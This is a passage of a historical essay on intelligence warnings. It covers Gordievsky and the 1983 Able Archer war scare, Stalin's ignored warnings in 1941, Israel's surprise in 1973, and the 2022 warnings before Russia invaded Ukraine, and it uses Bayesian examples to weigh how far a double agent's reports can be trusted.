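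The KGB's stations abroad, called residencies, had to report alarming information even if their officers doubted it. Gordievsky later said that the London residency ignored the demands until it saw that Moscow was serious, and in the summer of 1983 sent reports that may have added to the hysteria. Such reports were nearly worthless as evidence because Moscow would have received them whether or not an attack was coming, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. A worried reader there could still take them as confirmation.

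The fear seemed absurd to Western analysts, who knew that NATO had no plan to attack. Soviet officials did not know this, and they had reasons for suspicion. Many senior commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) also emphasises its influence on RYAN. The Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Warsaw Pact exercises always had NATO launching its surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre. The United States was due to start deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983, and Soviet officials said that these could hit Moscow. An analyst in Washington could have concluded from public sources that the fear was possible, but could not have learned from them whether Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, actually felt it.

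### What Gordievsky reported

Gordievsky was deputy head of the London residency in 1983. Miles points out that he was promoted to head only in April 1985, not by 1983 as is commonly claimed. Soon after his promotion, the KGB recalled him to Moscow on suspicion of treason and interrogated him under house arrest. British intelligence smuggled him out that July.

From London, Gordievsky could see what Moscow was asking its spies to look for. He reported that from 1982 a group of specialists at headquarters had grown steadily more insistent that the West was planning an attack. He also described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, that ordered KGB stations abroad to report on a heightened alert at American bases. After his escape he gave a fuller account, with KGB documents, which a few American officials received in October 1985. He said Soviet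 leaders feared a strike aimed at killing them and thought the United States could prepare a surprise attack in seven to ten days.

Other evidence confirms much of this. East German files show the minister for state security and his foreign intelligence chief discussing RYAN with the KGB. The intelligence chief's complaint that it was a waste of time is strong evidence that the operation existed. An officer of another Warsaw Pact service, whose name American censors have removed, also described a standing order from Moscow to look for signs of an American first strike, and said he had been particularly busy during Able Archer.

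The evidence linking RYAN to the exercise is much weaker. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out mentions Able Archer, and Miles notes that nobody has found the November telegram in an archive. American investigators wrote that Soviet military intelligence sent its own residencies similar messages, but censors deleted the footnote that might have named the source.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters staff practised the messages that would release nuclear weapons, without moving any armies. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes a British report on what changed in 1983. NATO introduced new procedures and message formats, and its forces pretended to move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started at general alert. An eavesdropper would therefore have heard something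 closer to a real countdown. The British dated the exercise from 2 November, but American investigators dated it from 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter by Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, also rejects the earlier date, citing an Air Force report.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, chief of intelligence for the American air forces in Europe during the 1983 scare, described the Soviet reaction in a January 1989 memorandum, which appears in another State Department *Editorial Note* at the end of the same volume. The table combines his account with the investigators'.

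| What the Americans reported | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on alert on the evening of 2 November, with one squadron per regiment to be armed and ready within 30 minutes | At least 108 aircraft were on alert, if the order covered the whole force |
| A squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off its jamming pods because of a weight problem | Crews were fitting a wartime load that they had never carried before |
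| The 4th Air Army, in Poland, went on an alert that included preparing for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons" | Soviet commanders may have expected a real attack |
| Apart from reconnaissance, the air units stopped flying from 4 to 10 November | Commanders wanted as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, though 7 November was also a Soviet holiday |
| Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, far more than in earlier years | Moscow was checking whether American warships were moving forward |

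Perroots saw the first of these reports on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of the American air force, and Perroots advised him to wait. The report on the 4th Air Army did not arrive until 2 December, and Perroots later admitted that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen it in time.

The right response depended on what the Soviets believed. If they meant to attack, NATO needed to raise its readiness, but if they feared an attack, doing so might have convinced them that one was coming. Perroots had evidence about Soviet aircraft but not about what the Soviets believed. Gordievsky could report on the KGB's suspicions but, as Perroots stressed, knew nothing about the military alert.

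### Thatcher and Reagan

Gordievsky's reports had their clearest effect in London. On 23 March 1984 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, concluded that Soviet leaders seemed to accept that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack, perhaps under cover of an exercise. Three days later Margaret Thatcher's private secretary wrote that the prime minister found the report disturbing and wanted to discuss it with ministers (10 Downing Street, *Soviet Union*, 1984).

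10 Downing Street's *Soviet Concern about a Surprise NATO Attack* (1984) records their meeting on 10 April. Patrick Wright, the committee's chairman, explained that its members had disagreed about Able Archer because the Soviet reaction lacked some things they would have expected from a really nervous government. The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, had considered whether Moscow was feeding them disinformation, but thought they must accept the committee's conclusion. The ministers decided to approach Washington. They also discussed inviting a senior Soviet politician, "perhaps Mr. Gorbachev", who came that December. The intelligence may have helped prompt the invitation, but Thatcher had already begun seeking more contact with the Soviet bloc by visiting Hungary.

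In May, Thatcher agreed to give the Americans a paper on notifying Moscow of nuclear exercises in advance (Wright, 1984, *Soviet Concern about a Surprise NATO Attack*). The paper's argument held whether or not the Soviet fear was real. If the Soviets were pretending, they might reject the offer, which would not harm the West, and if they were frightened, they would want to negotiate. American officials were sceptical of the British assessment, but it led them to notify Moscow of a series of their own nuclear exercises that spring.

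None of these papers names Gordievsky, but they mention human sources, and ministers heard that the reports traced Soviet apprehension back to at least the spring of 1981, when RYAN began. Part of the assessment was very probably based on Gordievsky's information.

His effect on Ronald Reagan is harder to establish. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. The State Department's historians could not discover what prompted the entry. They found only one intelligence summary, dated 10 November, from which senior officials might have learned of the Soviet alert at the time.

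Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave two accounts that do not fit together well. In 1988 he said that he had discussed Gordievsky's reporting with the president several times, but that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways he could not let bother him or faking fear to intimidate him. He denied that the reporting had changed Reagan's policy, which he said had always been to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. In 2009, according to the National Security Archive, he recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia that November. Reagan's diary, written at the time, is better evidence than either recollection. It shows that he took the Soviet fear seriously, but it does not show that a spy's reporting persuaded him to.

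### The estimate of 1984 and the report of 1990

In May 1984, American intelligence agencies completed a special estimate, the CIA's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and that the war talk was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy and stir up peace movements abroad. They concluded this mainly because the Soviet armed forces as a whole had not gone on combat alert and Soviet diplomats did not sound afraid. The analysts considered the reaction to Able Archer somewhat greater than usual, but thought that by limiting it to selected air units Moscow had shown that it expected no attack.

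The analysts thought that Soviet propaganda had spread through the security services and come out again through human sources like Gordievsky. It had quite possibly made officers anxious without reflecting what the leaders believed. This was a serious argument that could account for much of what an officer in London would see. But the analysts admitted that they lacked adequate information about the leaders' state of mind, how the Politburo made decisions, and how the Soviets had read American exercises. These gaps covered most of the question, so "strongly" was an overstatement.

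Although William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had issued the estimate, in June he sent Reagan a memorandum describing a "rather stunning array of indicators" that made the Soviet concern look more genuine. Reagan called the events "really scary".

Perroots was still unhappy with how the agencies had treated the episode when he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1989. His memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel outside the agencies. The board read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and reported in February 1990. It had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how worried they had been. It thought some Soviet forces had apparently been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike.

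The board's strongest criticism was of the estimate's method. The analysts had explained away awkward facts one at a time, without warning Reagan of the consequences of being wrong or working out what a frightened Soviet Union would do. The absence of a general alert did not prove that Soviet leaders were unafraid, because a government afraid of provoking an attack might have prepared a few units quietly instead. The board noted that Soviet commanders had tried to hide many of their measures.

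The board's review also had weaknesses. It listed no Soviet officials among its interviews, and it admitted relying on information that analysts did not have in 1984, chiefly Gordievsky's fuller account of 1985. CIA staff replied that Perroots had raised nothing new, but the agencies had already changed their position in 1988, when they accepted that at least some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise NATO attack possible.

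### The case against a near miss

The board's censored report became public in 2015 and encouraged writers who believed that Able Archer had nearly started a nuclear war. Miles argues that it had not, and that most accounts claiming so trace back to Gordievsky. He thinks RYAN could not have raised the alarm because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made, and the services did not agree on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. The Politburo discussed domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member at the time, said later that it had never discussed Able Archer.

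Warsaw Pact officers also knew a good deal about Able Archer. An East German report described its scenario beforehand and explained that the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect how NATO saw the real situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent inside NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war.

Miles's strongest argument is that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO's staff began rehearsing the use of nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. The American board, however, thought the Soviets had withdrawn the alert by 11 November, when normal flying resumed in East Germany. If the alert lasted until the exercise ended, Miles's argument fails.

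Documents released over the past decade also complicate Miles's case. The National Security Archive (2018) published a Soviet General Staff article of February 1984, which opened with a warning from the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. Perroots's memorandum appeared only in 2021, after Miles's article, and its report of nuclear preparations in the 4th Air Army is hard to reconcile with his picture of a calm response. The State Department removed the memorandum from its history after a court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the original. The National Security Archive (2025) then republished it, with a CIA paper that left open how far the war scare had been a real fear and how far parts of the Soviet system had created or used it.

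Miles is probably right that the world did not come close to nuclear war that November. There is very little evidence of a decision to strike first, and Soviet missile forces never reached a wartime level of readiness. Some senior Soviet officers could still have been afraid, and Fischer came to hold both views.

### Telling fear from propaganda

Soviet speeches about the danger of war could have reflected either real fear or a bluff, and the military alerts were only somewhat better evidence of fear. Secret instructions to spies were better still, because ordering KGB officers in London to watch blood drives could not frighten Western voters unless Moscow expected one of those officers to pass the order on. The British had to consider that possibility in 1984. It looks far-fetched now, because similar orders went to allied services whose files historians have since opened.

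Gordievsky's access therefore showed, as analysis of the speeches could not, that the war scare was more than a show for foreigners. It did not show why Moscow had given the orders, because orders that Andropov gave out of fear would have looked the same from London as orders he gave out of ambition. Andropov needed the support of the armed forces to become leader, and CIA staff later suggested that the KGB had played up the threat to help him win it. Gordievsky never believed in the threat himself, and told his debriefers in 1985 that the hysteria might have been an internal political ploy.

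Even a source in Andropov's office might have struggled to tell how much he feared war, because his private statements differed. In a secret 1981 speech, which the National Security Archive obtained from the KGB's files in Ukraine, he spoke of a "real risk of the outbreak of war". That July he told the East German minister for state security that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

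## Correct warnings that were not believed: 1941, 1973 and 2022

*Strategic warning* is notice that another state is preparing a major attack, given early enough for a government to respond. *Tactical warning* comes when the attack is hours away or has begun. Gordievsky reported Soviet fears of an attack that nobody was planning, and British ministers took him seriously. In 1941, 1973 and 2022, intelligence services correctly warned of attacks, but leaders who needed to act on the warnings did not believe them, or believed them only in the last hours.

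Even a true and vital secret stolen by a spy is decisive only if the government uses it. An officer has to send the report up, and a leader has to believe it and accept the risk of acting on something that may prove false. Frank Leith Jones (2026) argues in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study of intelligence sharing over Ukraine, that a warning is no help unless it persuades the decision-maker to act.

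### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She called evidence that points to a particular enemy action a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it *noise*. In September 1941, Tokyo had told its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. With hindsight this was a signal, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports, and American officers thought the message was routine. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant evidence but far too much noise.

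Noise includes accurate reports of plans that the enemy later changes, as well as rumours and deliberate deception. It makes alarming reports more likely when no attack is coming, which lowers their likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

If a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a neighbour will attack this month, the odds are 1 to 19. If a report then arrives that is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, or about 34 per cent. The report is strong, since it moves the odds as far as nine months of reporting on Cuba did in the CIA's 1967 test, but the leader can still correctly say that there will probably be no attack.

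Whether to mobilise at a probability of 34 per cent depends on how much harm a surprise would do compared with a needless mobilisation. If a surprise would do ten times as much harm, and mobilising would prevent that harm, mobilising is worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent. The calculation changes if mobilising might itself start the war.

The effect of a warning also depends on what the leader thinks of its source. A leader who believes that foreigners are planting such reports might put the chance of receiving one at 90 per cent if an attack is coming and 60 per cent if it is not. The report is then only 1.5 times as likely if an attack is coming, and it raises the probability of attack from 5 per cent to about 7. Ten independent reports of this kind would raise it to 75 per cent, but if the leader thinks a single conspiracy produced all ten, they count as one.

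### What Stalin's agents reported

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939. Germany broke it on 22 June 1941 with an invasion code-named Barbarossa. Soviet intelligence had agents in two places where they could hear of the plan.

Richard Sorge was a German journalist in Tokyo, a member of the Nazi Party and an officer of the GRU. He was so close to the German ambassador, Eugen Ott, that he often worked from the embassy, and visitors from Berlin briefed the two men together. In Berlin, Arvid Harnack was an official in the Economics Ministry and Harro Schulze-Boysen an officer in the Air Ministry. Both opposed the Nazis and talked to Alexander Korotkov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy. *Richard Sorge* (Oleson, 2024) and *A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy* (Saitō, 2023), which draws on the published GRU files, give the main cables from Tokyo. The table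 lists them alongside the reports from Berlin.

| Date | Source | What the report said |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | Harnack | Germany would go to war with the Soviet Union early the next year |
| 28 December 1940 | Sorge | If the Soviet Union acted against German interests, Germany could occupy it as far as a line through Kharkov, Moscow and Leningrad |
| 27 March 1941 | Schulze-Boysen | Germany had decided to attack and would do so very soon |
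| 2 April | Schulze-Boysen | The invasion plans were complete; he listed railway targets for bombing |
| 17 April | Schulze-Boysen | The Germans were still undecided, though preparations went on |
| May | Sorge | 150 divisions were ready, and Berlin expected Leningrad to fall within two months |
| 30 May | Sorge | The invasion would begin in the second half of June; Ott was 95 per cent certain of war |
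| 1 June | Sorge | War would start around 15 June |
| 16 June | Harnack and Schulze-Boysen | Preparations were complete |

The agents agreed that an attack was likely but disagreed about when, and other Soviet sources named still more dates. In *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, an interview, the Russian archivist Kirill Anderson says that Moscow knew Germany was preparing for war, and that Stalin's doubts were about the timing. His intelligence agencies sometimes contradicted one another. By mid-June most of the predicted dates had passed. According to a text on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the only ones left were 22 to 25 June, from a report of 16 June, and 21 or 22 June. If those passed too, it would soon be too late in the year to invade.

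Some of the failed predictions may have been right when the agents sent them. Hitler had ordered his forces to be ready to invade the Soviet Union by 15 May 1941, then postponed the invasion while they conquered Yugoslavia and Greece. Stalin could not tell whether the attack had been postponed or the warnings were false, and each predicted date that passed without an attack made the next one less believable.

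Officers in Moscow also distrusted Sorge personally. They marked his December cable "doubtful material", though they forwarded it to Stalin. According to HistoryNet, they filed the cable of 1 June with telegrams "intended as provocations". Stalin dismissed an earlier warning with an obscenity about its author. Moscow did not always see Sorge's full text, because his radio operator, Max Clausen, had lost enthusiasm for the work and was cutting the reports before he sent them.

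Pavel Fitin, head of foreign intelligence in the Soviet security service, took the final Berlin report to Stalin on 17 June. He described the meeting in a 1970 memoir, published in English as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin, 2015). Stalin asked what sort of man the source was. Fitin replied that he was a German who shared their ideas, worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed. Stalin said "Disinformation!" and sent him away. Fitin and his minister then cabled Berlin to have the report checked, but the Germans attacked before an answer came.

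Fitin remembered the report as naming 22 June, but he was writing nearly thirty years later, when everyone knew the date. The text that Russian archivists published after the Cold War is less exact. It says that Germany had finished its preparations and could attack at any time, and its list of first bombing targets includes a power station and car repair shops, which would be odd targets for the opening hours of a war. Fitin's memory of Stalin's reaction is more reliable, because Stalin also wrote on the report that the man in the German air staff was not a source but a "disinformer".

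### Wilful blindness or ambiguous evidence

Stalin thought Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before settling his war with Britain. He distrusted warnings from Churchill and Roosevelt because both would gain if Germany and the Soviet Union fought. He assumed warnings in the foreign press were planted, since he planted stories in newspapers himself. He also expected Germany, which was short of raw materials, to prefer Soviet deliveries to war. He was right about British interests and German shortages.

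Germany designed its deception to fit these beliefs. German officials said that troops were moving east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. The Germans also controlled one of the Soviet station's informants in Berlin, a Latvian journalist. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, reprinted two letters in which Hitler gives Stalin the same explanation and promises on his honour not to attack. The originals have not surfaced, and historians dispute whether Hitler wrote the letters.

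Murphy argued in his 2005 book that Stalin was wilfully blind. *What Stalin Knew*, a review of the book by the CIA historian Steury (2006), cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Murphy also showed that Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and that Stalin's police shot him in October 1941. Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin, and prospered. In a passage quoted by HistoryNet, Murphy blames "Stalin's insistence on accepting German deception as truth".

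The Israeli historian Gabriel Gorodetsky gives Stalin's reasoning more credit. He considers the evidence ambiguous, since many reports suggested that Hitler would present demands before attacking or that German leaders were still divided. Stalin also wanted time to rebuild an army that his own purges had wrecked. Gorodetsky sees the Soviet divisions on the frontier as a show of force meant to deter Hitler. Stalin let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory without firing on them, so that Hitler would have no pretext to attack.

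Steury thinks Murphy is right overall but faults him for treating almost everything as a warning. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to two battleships in May 1941 did not necessarily have anything to do with an invasion. The German ambassador in Moscow also gave the Soviets a warning, which Steury calls bizarre. Once Stalin believed in a plot to deceive him, he took any ambiguity or hint of self-interest as confirmation, and ten reports had no more weight with him than one.

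The ambiguity excuses Stalin for not knowing the day of the attack, but it's a poor excuse for leaving the army unready. By mid-June he had evidence of a huge German force on his border, and other signs that were hard to explain as British intrigue. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of archive documents, includes a police telegram about a German firm recalling its specialists from Leningrad by 22 June. Even a moderate probability of attack would have justified dispersing his aircraft and putting the frontier divisions on alert.

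Stalin feared that an alert would provoke Hitler. Perroots faced the same dilemma in 1983 and also chose to wait, but he was judging a brief alert by a few air units, whereas Stalin had watched the German army gather for months. Late on 21 June 1941 Stalin finally ordered the border districts to combat readiness, but warned them not to respond to provocations. Many units had not received the order when the Germans attacked a few hours later.

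### Sorge's reports on Japan

Sorge's reputation depends even more on what he reported after the invasion, when Moscow needed to know whether Japan would attack from the east. One of his agents, Hotsumi Ozaki, advised the Japanese prime minister. Sorge reported on 12 July that Japan would join the war if the Red Army was defeated and otherwise stay neutral. On 23 August he added that Japanese soldiers were getting tropical uniforms, and in mid-September that Japan would not attack that year. Stalin initialled the July telegram. Soviet divisions moved west from Siberia and the Far East, and many writers have concluded that Sorge saved Moscow.

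Oleson cites an analysis by the historian Nigel Askey that makes this hard to accept. Between 23 June and the end of December, 28 divisions went west from the Urals, Central Asia, Siberia and the Far East. Only 14 went in August or later, when Sorge's reports could have had any influence, and those 14 were spread along the front from Finland to southern Ukraine. Shimizu Ryotaro, a military historian at NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, also thinks the Cold War turned much of Sorge's record into myth. In the autumn the GRU was still worried that Japan might reach a compromise with the United States. Sorge probably made it easier for Stalin to send some divisions west, but Stalin was already sending others before Sorge's reports could have influenced him.

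### Israel's Concept

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. Its military intelligence service, which Eli Zeira headed from 1972, judged the danger of another war by a theory that Israelis later called the Concept. According to the theory, Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and missiles that could threaten Israeli cities, and Syria would not attack without Egypt.

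The Concept was based on good evidence. Its main source was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan had offered himself to the Israeli embassy in London in 1970, and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, ran him from there. His documents showed that Egypt wanted these weapons from Moscow and did not think it could fight without them. But in October 1972 Sadat told his generals that he would fight a limited war with the weapons he had, and he dismissed the war minister, who objected. Marwan reported the change, according to his biographer, the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, but Zeira's analysts kept the theory.

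In April 1973 Marwan warned that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, put his forces on a long and expensive alert. No attack came. Sadat later said that he had planned one for May and postponed it. If so, Marwan's report was as accurate as the ones that named May 1941. In Israel the warning looked like a false alarm. Zeira's standing rose, and ministers became less willing to pay for another alert.

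On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. He said a sensitive source had told him Syrian units were in position to attack. Meir asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, and he said he thought the two would cooperate. He gave no date. Israeli intelligence already knew about the Syrian deployment, and most of its senior officers decided he had told them little new. His warning was also easy to discount under the Concept, the belief that Egypt was not ready for war and that Syria would not attack without it.

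The army photographed the Suez Canal on 4 October and found far more Egyptian artillery and bridging equipment than before. That night the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. In a paper issued on 5 October, Israeli military intelligence described the Egyptian preparations at length and said they looked like signs of an attack. It still judged the probability of war low because it believed Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. The analysts had no recent evidence for this belief. They had inferred Sadat's opinion from the Concept and gave it more weight than the photographs.

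Bar-Joseph adds that Zeira had refused to switch on special listening devices inside Egypt that might have confirmed the preparations, and had let Elazar believe they were working. Elazar would then have taken their silence as evidence of peace. Zeira disputed this account. An Israeli commission of inquiry later blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept and recommended that Zeira leave his post.

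### Marwan's last warning

Late on 4 October Marwan telephoned his Mossad handler from Paris, used a code word that meant war, and asked to see the head of the service, Zvi Zamir, in London. They met the following night. Marwan said that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, 6 October, at about sunset. Zamir's message reached Meir and her ministers at around four in the morning. The attack came at two in the afternoon, so Israel had about ten hours' warning, while the army's plans had assumed at least 48.

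Elazar wanted a full mobilisation and an air strike on Syria. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted to call up fewer men. Meir refused the strike, partly because she feared the United States would blame Israel for the war. She approved a large mobilisation at about nine, after nearly half the warning time had passed.

Marwan was wrong about the hour of the attack. Egyptian planners had wanted to attack late in the day and the Syrians at dawn, and they settled on two in the afternoon only a few days beforehand. Marwan, who was travelling abroad, may not have heard. The error hurt Israel in Sinai, where commanders planned to move their tanks up to the canal late in the afternoon, and most of the tanks were still in the rear when the Egyptians crossed. On the Golan, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced well over a thousand Syrian ones. The first reserve units arrived that night, and Bar-Joseph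 argues that Israel would have lost the heights without the extra hours of warning. That is plausible, since the Syrians nearly took them anyway, but it requires a guess at how fast the reserves would have moved if they had been called up only when the fighting began.

Zeira and the historian Ahron Bregman, who identified Marwan publicly in 2002, have argued that he was a double agent working for Egypt. They point to the alarm in the spring and to the final warning, which came late and gave the wrong hour. They also think that Egypt used him to feed Israel the Concept. Marwan died in 2007 after falling from the balcony of his London flat, and a coroner could not establish how he fell. Egypt buried him with honours, and President Hosni Mubarak denied that he had spied for anyone.

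Bar-Joseph replies that a double agent protecting a surprise attack would have said nothing on 5 October. Egypt expected to lose thousands of men crossing the canal, and ten hours' warning could have given Israel time to strike first, as Elazar wanted. Egyptian intelligence might have accepted some risk to keep Marwan credible, but it is hard to see what later use of him would have justified this one. Mubarak's praise is weak evidence, because Egypt had an obvious interest in hiding that Nasser's son-in-law had sold its war plans. Zeira also had a motive to call Marwan a double agent, since that would make Zeira the victim of a brilliant operation rather than a man who had misread accurate reports. Bar-Joseph's case is much stronger, although Marwan may have held back some of what he knew to keep his options open with both sides.

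### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Vladimir Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American agencies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, intelligence services and armed forces, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news outlet Espreso (2022) of the Washington Post's August 2022 account of these events.

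The sources differ on how much of this came from spies. The Post credited satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources, and a passage of its article on the bookmarking site Seenthis describes the intercepts and human sources as essential to determining Putin's plans. The Guardian's investigation of February 2026 found that satellite images and intercepts had supplied most of the evidence, and one participant commented, "No human source detected". That does not prove there was none, because officials have good reason to hide an agent who may still be in Moscow. The Intercept (2022) reported that several former officials doubted that the Americans could listen to Putin himself. They thought it more likely that intercepts had picked up other people, because orders for so large an operation had to pass through many officials.

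The Russian troops were easy to photograph. They first gathered near the Ukrainian border in the spring of 2021, and when most went home, the Americans noticed that some soldiers and equipment stayed. The build-up resumed in the autumn. A bluff would also have involved moving troops, so analysts looked for preparations that a bluff would not need. Pentagon analysts thought the deployment was larger and more expensive than a bluff required. British officials noticed that units that had exercised in Belarus stayed there and kept large stocks of ammunition. Later the Russians moved blood supplies towards the border.

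For months, nobody in Washington could say whether Putin would order an invasion of Ukraine. The CIA reported in December, and again in January, that he had not decided, and it concluded only in February that he would invade. If the agency was right, he did not settle on a date until very late, and no source could have supplied it earlier. Officials nevertheless suggested 20 January and then 16 February, and both days passed without an invasion. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that an attack would come within days, and it began on the 24th.

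### Why France and Germany judged differently

Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that the United States shared vast amounts of intelligence with France, Germany and the European Union, and that Britain had independently reached the same assessment as the Americans. But when Avril Haines, the American intelligence director, presented the warning in Brussels, only Britain and the Baltic states among the NATO allies took it seriously, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*.

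French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian deployment. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, said afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They did not accept that an invasion was coming until the evening before. They were right that Russia would suffer heavily, and by August 2023 American officials were privately putting Russian casualties at about 300,000. But Putin didn't expect such losses, and the French had estimated what a well-informed Russian leader would do. Kent's office had made the same mistake about Khrushchev in 1962.

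Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January 2022 that Russia was ready to attack Ukraine but had not yet decided to. The CIA was telling Biden almost exactly the same thing. The two agencies disagreed about how likely such preparations were to lead to an order to attack. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

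The warnings of 2022 also depended on how far allies trusted Washington. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), an American blog post, quotes the Washington Post on how French and German officials remembered emphatic American claims about Iraq that had proved false. Some also recalled that Washington had just overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive. The Americans and British feared leaks, so they withheld raw intercepts and said little about their human sources. A sceptical ally therefore could not judge the most important evidence and had to decide how far to trust the people presenting it. A report that might have had a likelihood ratio of ten in Washington had a lower one in Paris, where its value depended on the record of American intelligence as well as on the intercepts.

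Biden also ordered officials to publish simplified versions of the findings, including Russian plans to stage a pretext for war. Jones points out that every such release shows the adversary which person or organisation the Americans are watching, which helps it close the leak. Publication did not deter Putin, but it made his pretexts harder to believe. The months of warning also gave governments time to prepare sanctions and Britain time to send anti-tank weapons.

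The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told Biden in January that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets. His government feared that frightened people would flee and leave the country easier to conquer. He could therefore have thought an invasion quite possible and still refused to say so in public. But an intelligence adviser close to him believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing, and the armed forces expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where they had been fighting since 2014. They treated the Russian troops north of Kyiv as a diversion. When the attack came, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians in that area by about twelve to one.

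### Misjudging the war itself

The agencies that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 misjudged how the war would go. American officials thought Kyiv could easily fall, and Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. The error came partly from counting tanks and aircraft, which do not show how well an army will fight. Analysts had also seen the Afghan army collapse six months earlier. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment".

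Access to Russian plans could not correct the error, because the Russians had made it too. They expected to take Kyiv within about three days, and brought supplies for a short war and dress uniforms for a parade. A stolen copy of the plan would have given Washington Putin's intentions along with his mistaken forecast of how the invasion would go. The Americans offered to evacuate Zelensky, but he stayed, and by early April the Russian army had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

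## Double agents and controlled sources

Leaders who disbelieve a true warning often suspect that the enemy planted it. Stalin thought so in 1941, and Eli Zeira later said the same about Ashraf Marwan. Such suspicions are sometimes correct. Some controlled sources, or double agents, work from the start for the service they are supposed to be spying on, and others change sides after capture, usually to save their lives. A few don't exist, because a service can keep sending messages in the name of a dead spy or invent one.

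Experienced analysts trust a source whose reports are detailed, agree with one another and with other evidence, and have proved right before. These tests catch many fabricators, who have to guess at the details. The tests work badly against an intelligence service that controls the source, because the service knows the truth and can choose how much of it to release. It can supply accurate details for years and then add a falsehood that fits them. An analyst who ignored detail would be harder to deceive in this way, but would learn little from honest agents.

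### What a small doubt costs

Suppose a source reports an attack with probability 0.9 if one is coming and 0.01 if none is. The likelihood ratio is 90, enough to raise a 5 per cent chance of attack to 83 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy controls the source and would have it report an attack in either case, perhaps to make a rival mobilise for nothing. The probabilities become:

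- if an attack is coming: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91
- if none is coming: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

The ratio falls to 0.91 / 0.109, or about 8, so the same report now raises the 5 per cent chance only to about 31 per cent.

Better reporting by the source would hardly help. Even if the source never made a mistake when honest, the ratio would still be only 10, because the enemy would go on producing false alarms. The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that the enemy controls the source. Even a 1 per cent chance of control would halve the original ratio of 90.

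An enemy planning an attack would rather the source stayed silent. If the source is honest, silence is about ten times as probable when no attack is coming as when one is. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is keeping the source quiet, that ratio falls to about five.

### How the British ran German spies

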